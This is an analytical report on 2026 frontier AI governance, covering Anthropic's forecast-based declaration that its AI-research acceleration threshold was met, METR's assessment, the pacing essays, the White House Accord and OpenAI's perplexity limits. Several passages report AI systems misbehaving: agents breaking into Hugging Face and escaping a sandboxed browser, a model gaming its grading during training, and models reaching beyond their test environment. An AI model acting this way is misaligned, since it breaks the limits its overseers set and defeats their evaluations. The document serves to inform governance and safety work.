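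The similarly named *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) does not fill the gap. OpenAI published it in May 2026, before the incident, to explain how its practices fit laws in California and the European Union. It describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

It is also unclear who at OpenAI is assessing catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which did this work. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

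OpenAI therefore has several Critical models, and its framework still requires it to halt development of such models until it has specified safeguards for them. The only public specification of these safeguards is the short description in the September announcement, and OpenAI can change that description without amending the framework.

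## A threshold declared met on the strength of a forecast, 2025 to November 2026

OpenAI rated Astra Critical after experts had watched it break out of a hardened browser. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research had been met. It based this on what it expected from future models and did not claim that any existing model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic added this threshold to its policy in October 2024. Faster AI research could bring every other danger sooner and leave the company too little time to test its models. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) split the threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher if it could dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute.

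### The lower level becomes hard to rule out

If a model crossed the lower level, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the main risks from a model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic determined that neither Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, nor Opus 4.6 had crossed it. But Anthropic also wrote that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. For example, according to one Claude system card, the model was close to the maximum score on every AI research test, and the median heavy user estimated that it doubled their output. In a discussion of the card on Wunan's LessWrong page, a commenter doubted the estimates because METR had earlier found that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

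Anthropic responded by writing the kind of case the threshold would have required. It had piloted this in October 2025, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published a report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. They found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that Anthropic's released models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe through sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gave an outside opinion based on unredacted drafts. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage report for every later leading model that was clearly more capable. It published the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February 2026, and METR (2026) reviewed that too.

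This was precautionary activation, as with ASL-3, but it was easier because the lower level mainly required a written argument. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced both levels with a single, more demanding threshold. This removed the lower level just as it was becoming difficult to show that Anthropic's models were below it. Anthropic has since acknowledged in the policy that "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" might be sensible, but it has not added any.

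### What it means to double the rate of progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that the phrase meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve overall.

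A footnote gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make each unit of it three times as useful, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two years of progress in one would mean growth of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Growth of 18 times, twice the normal multiple, would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate of progress, because each year's growth multiplies what came before.

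Doubling researchers' productivity does much less, since it doesn't directly add chips. Even if methods then improved twice as fast, they would become nine times better instead of three. With computing power still tripling, effective compute would grow 27-fold, which is 1.5 times the normal rate.

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so they can't turn all their extra productivity into results. Suppose, for illustration, that research output rises with the square root of productivity. Doubling productivity then raises the overall rate of progress by only about a fifth. To double the rate, researchers would have to become nine times as productive.

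Productivity could therefore more than double without the company reaching the threshold. In July 2026, METR (2026) published a calculation for researchers who used to spend half their time coding and whose code output increases eightfold with AI. They become about 2.8 times as productive, or 2.3 to 2.7 times if AI mostly speeds up less important code. Under the square-root assumption, a 2.8-fold gain would make overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. Kwa, who made the calculation, notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. For example, the extra code may be wordier, or may test more ideas without finding good ones more often.

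Version 3.1 defined two ways of reaching the threshold:

- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly explain much of the increase, and the trend must be capable of leading to still faster progress.

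The words "or expects" made it possible to declare the threshold met on a forecast.

On 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) made the second route harder. Under the April wording, the company could have crossed the threshold while progress was steady or even slowing, if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. Progress must now also be twice the fastest rate Anthropic had sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI, and further acceleration must be likely, not just possible. The reasoning is sound, but Anthropic tightened the threshold when its models may already have been close to it. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

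### The August report

Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, concluded that the danger from automated research was low, but METR (2026) wrote in its May review that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of its staff, which METR considered nearly uninformative because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

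The second Risk Report, published on 14 August, covered February to July. Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low. It wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which put it below the threshold. Even if it had crossed the threshold, the policy would have required a delay only in particular competitive situations, so the policy gave Anthropic no reason to stop. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was not slowing development broadly, but did not plan to release Model 2, an internal model that seemed more powerful than Mythos.

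The case for being below the threshold was fragile. Anthropic's clearest tests no longer registered improvements, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, found Anthropic noticeably less confident in its "low" rating than before. Much therefore depended on the estimate of how far AI had accelerated research.

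Anthropic was more candid about that estimate in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central figure was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

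METR was right about this, because nobody could measure the acceleration precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public wording therefore gave a misleading impression of certainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. If Anthropic had applied the "cannot rule out" standard it used for biological weapons in 2025, it would probably have had to treat the threshold as crossed in August. The current policy has no such standard for AI research and counts the threshold as met only when Anthropic determines that it is.

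Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. METR saw the private version through a separate arrangement with the company.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Under that arrangement, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They also saw test scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

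METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Rise in scores compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times as fast |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
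| Result when the analysis includes other developers' models | 1.4 |
| Share of the acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The lower result with other developers' models might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models were less tuned to these tests than its rivals' were. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year.

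These figures do not quite show that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold. If progress was 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast. AI would then have multiplied the rate by about 1.6, but the policy requires 2. The same calculation gives slightly more than 2 at the top of the confidence interval, so the data did not settle whether the threshold had been crossed. It is also unclear how well scores on tidy tasks reflect progress on messier work.

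Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove information that could speed up other developers, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

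### The declaration of 10 November

METR published its assessment on 5 November, while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares. A draft of Anthropic's prospectus said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the draft to say it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said it had not based this determination on what it had observed in current models.

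The day before, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

At this threshold, the policy calls for Anthropic to carry out the security research, record-keeping and behaviour tests in its own plan. It also calls for Risk Reports on this work, reviewed by at least one outside expert. Anthropic had already launched the security projects by April. The declaration did not oblige the company to stop training, withhold a model or limit internal use.

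Anthropic's two promises to delay development depend on what its competitors do, and they probably did not apply also. The company could hardly show that it had a clear lead while OpenAI was selling Astra, or that every relevant rival had good safeguards.

Even the requirement for outside review is uncertain. The strict rule applies only if a particular model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic declared the threshold met without naming one. It could argue that the strict rule does not apply yet, although it promises a review anyway in its summary of the plan. The next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, should show which reading Anthropic adopts.

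Anthropic disclosed its determination in the filing but did not change the policy. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, two days after announcing a delay to its next pretraining run.

### Whether a forecast should count

Forecasts are especially useful for this threshold because the danger is the speed of progress itself. METR needed about a year of scores to estimate that the rate of progress had doubled. If a company waits a year for that evidence and then starts a security project that takes another year, its models will have made four years' worth of progress at the old rate by the time the project is finished, even if progress does not accelerate further. A forecast lets the company start sooner, and it can still make one when its models are too capable for the tests to measure.

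But Anthropic's declaration is almost impossible to prove wrong. The statement in the filing gives no date by which progress should have doubled and no score that would show the doubling. If progress does not double by the end of 2027, the company can say that it expected the change later, or that its precautions prevented it.

A company can also choose when to announce a forecast. Expectations had counted under the policy since April, and in August Anthropic already thought it might have passed a factor of two. It could have declared the threshold met then if it expected progress to speed up further. Instead it did so five days after METR's assessment and shortly before selling shares. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, criticised the company for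 racing towards AI that can build itself.

The share sale gave Anthropic reasons unrelated to safety for making the statement. A company that fails to warn investors of a known risk may face lawsuits, and the warning could also attract investors. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company presented self-improving AI as central to its business plan and expected to lose to rivals without it. A simpler explanation for the change is that METR's findings made it awkward to keep writing that the threshold was only imminent. These explanations are compatible.

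Anthropic probably found it easier to declare the threshold met because doing so had few consequences. Karnofsky had argued that staff would assess models more honestly if a crossing no longer triggered a pause, and the declaration fits his prediction. The declaration is weaker evidence of restraint than OpenAI's decision to stop some of its work on Astra. Anthropic could make its forecast more informative by publishing the index score it expects by a particular date and letting METR check the result.

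## Slowing down without a crossed threshold, July to December 2026

Four months before Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the same danger. It warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people could understand or control them. More than 1,000 people signed it in July, and the total later reached 1,386.

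The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. One such tool might be a check on whether a rival has cut back its training. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, joint restraint can fail because companies find out too late that a rival has sped up.

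Amodei signed the statement, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and senior scientists at Google DeepMind and Meta. They have more power than almost anyone to slow their own companies, but the statement says each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, said the effort would work only if it were international and that a bad version could make things worse.

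John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the statement to help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. In the release game described earlier, a company that sees a rival's chief scientist sign might think it slightly more likely that the rival will hold back, although signing doesn't commit anyone to doing so. The signature can't help if the company does better by releasing, whatever the rival does.

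### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents had done little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

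Neither reason for slowing down depends on a crossed threshold. Anthropic had judged a month earlier that it was below its AI research threshold, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's. Amodei thought every leading company should act as if the break-in had happened to it.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
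2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners called for in 2023 would have achieved little at the time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models about what can go wrong. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent it on alignment.

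This is a good argument for slowing down before a threshold instead of at it. A developer that waits for the crossing has to do the same research on a model that may already be dangerous. But by the same argument, a delay is worth little unless the developer does more safety work in the meantime.

### Replies and the White House Accord

*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the leaders of some other large AI companies joined the call within two days. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman and Pachocki have both said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. That position is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which still has a competitor clause.

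On 29 September, President Trump and six technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI that day.) The six were Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk, and the chief executives of Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia: Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

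- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They should also ensure that models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways".
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the fixes.

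None of these layers requires a company to delay, restrict or withhold a model. A company must monitor capabilities, but it decides for itself which results would justify stopping. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and the text allows that laws might eventually make sense. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump said the companies should police themselves.

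OpenAI's September training pause was still in force when Brockman signed the accord, but it had begun before the accord existed. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) writes that *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, the kind of internal team the accord describes will help only if executives listen to it. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

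Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. These results concern the model's behavior and don't show how close it is to a capability threshold.

The evidence of restraint at Meta and xAI is mostly signatures. Zuckerberg and Musk signed the accord, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the employees' statement. Meta has also disclosed that models reached beyond their environment during testing.

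No Chinese developer signed the accord, and METR lists three that have not published the frameworks they promised under the Seoul commitments. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could help both countries respond to an accident but would not limit what either builds.

### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) still rejects stopping AI development. He considers a stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he thinks companies must slow down enough to get through the present period safely, and he announces several steps that Anthropic is taking on its own.

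Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect model weights better and improve alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei said neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

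Anthropic had also recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. The pause delayed some launches. It keeps finished models from the public and is separate from the training delay, which postpones a model that doesn't exist yet. News reports tended to merge the two.

| Measure | What would end it | Link to a test |
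|---|---|---|
| Delay to pretraining | At least six weeks pass, and Anthropic is satisfied with its safety and security progress in January | None announced; the company judges its own progress |
| Pause in general release | The misuse classifiers reach the standard Anthropic thinks more capable models need | The clearest link, since testers can measure how often attacks get through |
| Limits on staff use of one frontier model | Further testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | Partial |
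| Waiting period for each new frontier model | 14 days pass | None |
| Transfer of staff to safety work | No end date for the first group | None |

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei describing the release standard as the one "we believe more capable models require". An outsider can't tell from this how many jailbreaks the classifiers would have to stop. Still, the pause resembles a threshold rule more than the other measures do, because a particular safeguard failed to meet a standard and the model can't be released until it does. The training delay has a minimum length and a review, so Anthropic could start the run in January after little progress or extend the delay indefinitely without contradicting its announcement.

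During the 14-day waiting period, Anthropic may not use a new model that "advances the frontier" for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is much longer than the 24 hours the company spent in February checking an early version of Mythos before giving it to staff. It gives testers time to notice some kinds of misbehaviour before the model can influence its successors. But the period ends on a fixed date, so a model with worrying results could go into use on day 15 unless Anthropic decides otherwise.

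The transfer of staff connects these delays to the argument of the September essay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Shifting people from building the next model to safety work could slow capability progress even after January.

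Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the training delay, though since April it had explicitly allowed for a voluntary pause.

### The law that Amodei wants

Amodei also asked for legislation that would bind every leading developer. It would require risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators embedded in companies, limit AI's role in building its successors, and give the government a way to slow the most advanced development. He proposed an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Anthropic's trial is less than a quarter as long as a 60-day wait.

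Amodei discusses two ways a government could slow AI development more generally. It could cap the computing power companies use for AI research, or block the training and deployment of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. He is open to both but prefers the second, because a company could then move faster by making its technology safer.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He prefers caps on computing power and expects disputes over which models to block, because so little is known about assessing these risks. The experience with biological weapons in 2025 supports him on this point, since months of tests could not settle whether several models had crossed a threshold. A cap applies whether or not testers can settle such questions, but it allows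 a careful company no more computing power than a careless one.

### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and Brockman argue that companies should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) summarises their two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit.

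Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI's recent model Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Their proposal does not specify where the limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI wants the limits to be shared so that careful companies do not fall behind, and says its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

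OpenAI suggests perplexity as a common metric. It measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its score depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next.

Suppose that the next three tokens are ones to which a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

1. Multiplied together, the three probabilities make 1/64.
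2. The cube root of 1/64 is 1/4, which is the model's typical probability for a correct token.
3. Perplexity is one divided by this number, so it is 4. The model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

A better model that gave each of the three tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Perfect prediction gives 1, the lowest possible score.

Pachocki (2026) proposed the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November and published OpenAI's scores for the first time. He gives the logarithm of perplexity, so the figures are below 1. The table converts the scores listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

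| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Perplexity has the advantage that developers can measure it during pretraining, before anyone has built tests for a particular danger. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power alone would miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who makes this point but is unsure that perplexity is the right measure for pacing.

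Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own scores and offered to collaborate, but raised three objections:

- *Perplexity misses much of what makes models capable.* A model can become far better at long tasks through reinforcement learning after pretraining. Pachocki himself notes that letting a model reason step by step does not lower its perplexity, although it helps the model solve problems.
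- *It is easy to game.* For example, a developer could include text similar to the test passages in its training data, or avoid training that would improve the score but add little useful ability.
- *It would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.* If a limit prevented them from improving pretraining, they would look for progress elsewhere.

The last objection is especially serious because OpenAI's agents had developed during training the habits that led to the Hugging Face break-in in July. A rule that shifts effort to reinforcement learning could therefore make models more dangerous without changing their perplexity scores. Pachocki partly anticipated this by proposing limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". But if those other measurements have to detect dangerous behaviour and skills, companies would still need the difficult tests that perplexity might have let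 them avoid.

Choosing the number is also hard. In the table, small changes in score accompanied large changes in ability, but researchers learned what each score meant only after building the model. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2023, when it had to set a warning threshold at one sixth of a dangerous level that nobody could identify.

### The stock market and the critics

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, eleven days before it announced the delay. Nolan reports that its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The price should have fallen if investors had expected a six-week delay to make Anthropic lose its place among the leaders. But rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, and these could also have affected the price. The company had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts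 thought they were overblown. One morning's trading therefore can't establish that a delay does a company little harm, but it makes it harder to argue that shareholders would never tolerate one.

Public criticism of Anthropic had been growing before the delay. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, spoke at the protest. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

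Critics of the second essay mostly objected that its measures were too small. Lifland calls it a step in the right direction, but he thinks many years of slowdown would be needed to make the risk very small. The United States does not have a lead that long over China, so he wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international deal. His group's modelling also suggests that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities less than the 14-day waiting period would if Anthropic kept to it.

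*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) questions the strategy behind the measures. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic leads the field and its good practices spread to rivals, but he admits that leading also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz argues that spreading these practices is not worth the acceleration if even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate, and that a company could set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that it could, but thinks the example would influence rivals less.

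The timing of Anthropic's appeals for restraint gives some support to the suspicion that they serve its own interests. The Next Web notes that on 1 June the company filed confidentially for an IPO, and four days later it called for a coordinated slowdown without promising to pause alone. Its reputation for safety also helps it hire. Amodei writes that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them, so that those companies will copy the practices.

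Some of the November measures are harder to explain as publicity. A company can get publicity without limiting its own staff's use of a model or moving more than 100 people off its product teams. The review in January should give better evidence of Anthropic's motives, particularly if a rival has released a stronger model by then and Anthropic's security is still not ready.

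## How much time the announced delays would buy

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Lifland published the figure on 1 December, the day after Amodei's second essay, and thinks it is slightly too low.

This estimate, like his figures for waiting periods, comes from a computer simulation of a feedback loop:

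1. Researchers use AI models to write code, run experiments and choose what to try next, so better models make research faster.
2. Faster research produces better models sooner.
3. Those models speed up research again.

A delay matters to the extent that it slows the loop in which AI models help researchers develop better models. If a company postpones a training run but its researchers keep working at almost the same speed, they still discover the methods that the run will use. But if the delay leaves them working with weaker models, they discover those methods later, which delays every subsequent model too.

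The project measures progress by milestones. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published shortly after the employees' statement in July 2026, defines two of them, and Lifland defines the one in between:

- *Automated Coder*: companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than give up AI.
- *Superhuman AI Researcher*: AI matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates their work.
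- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*: AI outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work, so it could automate nearly all white-collar jobs.

### The estimates for waiting periods

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates delays to a further milestone, superintelligence (ASI), or AI far more capable than people. It uses the project's latest model of this process.

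| Length of the wait | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The figures for superintelligence are larger mainly because it comes later, so the wait slows research for longer. Lifland's figures are medians over many possible futures, and he assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The two sets of estimates are close, but they aren't independent, because both rely on the same project's work.

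Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he had hoped for in September. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median date of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows down. If the date were 1 February 2028, the 14-day wait would move it to 9 March and the 60-day wait to early June.

### Why a repeated wait adds up

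Suppose that improvements in AI make research 4% faster every fortnight, so that its speed doubles in about eight months. (This is an illustrative figure, chosen to give a result close to the project's estimate for the six-week delay.)

A company postpones one training run by six weeks, and its researchers carry on with the models they have. Without the delay, their research would have been about 2% faster on average in the first two weeks, 6% in the next two and 10% in the last two. Over the six weeks, the company therefore loses about 2.5 days of progress. The gap doesn't grow much once the run starts, because the run uses the methods that the researchers discovered in the meantime and any chips that have arrived.

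With a 14-day wait for every model, researchers always use models that are two weeks out of date. This slows their research by about 4%, so they lose a little over half a day every two weeks.

| Time since the measure began | Lost through one six-week delay | Lost through a permanent 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 2.5 days | 1.7 days |
| 6 months | 2.5 days | 7 days |
| 1 year | 2.5 days | 15 days |

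The delay slows research more as the feedback loop speeds up. If research were getting 40% faster every fortnight, using models that were a fortnight old would lose about four days of progress out of every 14.

In this simplified picture, the total delay is roughly the length of the wait multiplied by the natural logarithm of the factor by which research has sped up. A 14-day wait causes a total delay of 14 days by the time research is 2.7 times as fast as at the start, and 28 days by the time it is 7.4 times as fast. This is why the estimated delays grow from one milestone to the next.

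The rule overstates the effect of long waits, because a wait also slows the rate at which research speeds up. Gould and Bostock's results show the same pattern, with a 60-day wait delaying superintelligence only 3.4 times as much as a 14-day wait, though it is 4.3 times as long.

A wait would slow progress far more if research stopped during it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day promise inadequate and supposes that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI is improving itself. If research stopped completely for 14 days at each generation, the total delay would be 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half that because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

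### What could make the estimates wrong

Anthropic's commitment is narrower than the rule in the simulation because the company decides which models advance the frontier and so require a delay. It could improve a model in many small steps and treat each step as too minor to require one.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a stricter version. The developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of a model's weights, and the waiting period would start then. Until it ended, staff could use that version only for safety testing, though they could continue to train it. The rule would cover a family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so small steps would eventually count.

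The estimates also implicitly assume that every leading developer waits. If Anthropic waits alone, a rival could reach the milestones first. A law could bind American companies but not Chinese ones. In July, the AI Futures Project put the US lead at four to eight months. It thought China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic, because the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. On these figures, the United States could probably delay for four months and keep its lead, but it would need an agreement to do so for several years.

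Disagreements about how AI research works can shift the forecasts by more than any of the announced delays. One important input is how quickly AI acquires research taste, or judgement about which experiments are worth running. The AI Futures Project assumes that this judgement improves by three standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) assumes that one part of it, recognising whether a good test score reflects real value, improves by only half a standard deviation. Its version of the model predicts Top-Expert-Dominating AI in February 2029 under that assumption, compared with June 2027 under the project's.

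Some inputs are personal judgements. In an earlier update from the AI Futures Project, one forecaster lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from 80% success on tasks that take a person three years to 80% success on tasks that take one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, while METR estimates about 80%. He argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, which then explains part of the acceleration. In the equation he uses, doubling research labour alone makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, while doubling both labour and computing power makes it twice as fast. If he is right, a waiting period would probably buy less time than the simulation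 suggests, because researchers would have weaker AI but just as much computing power.

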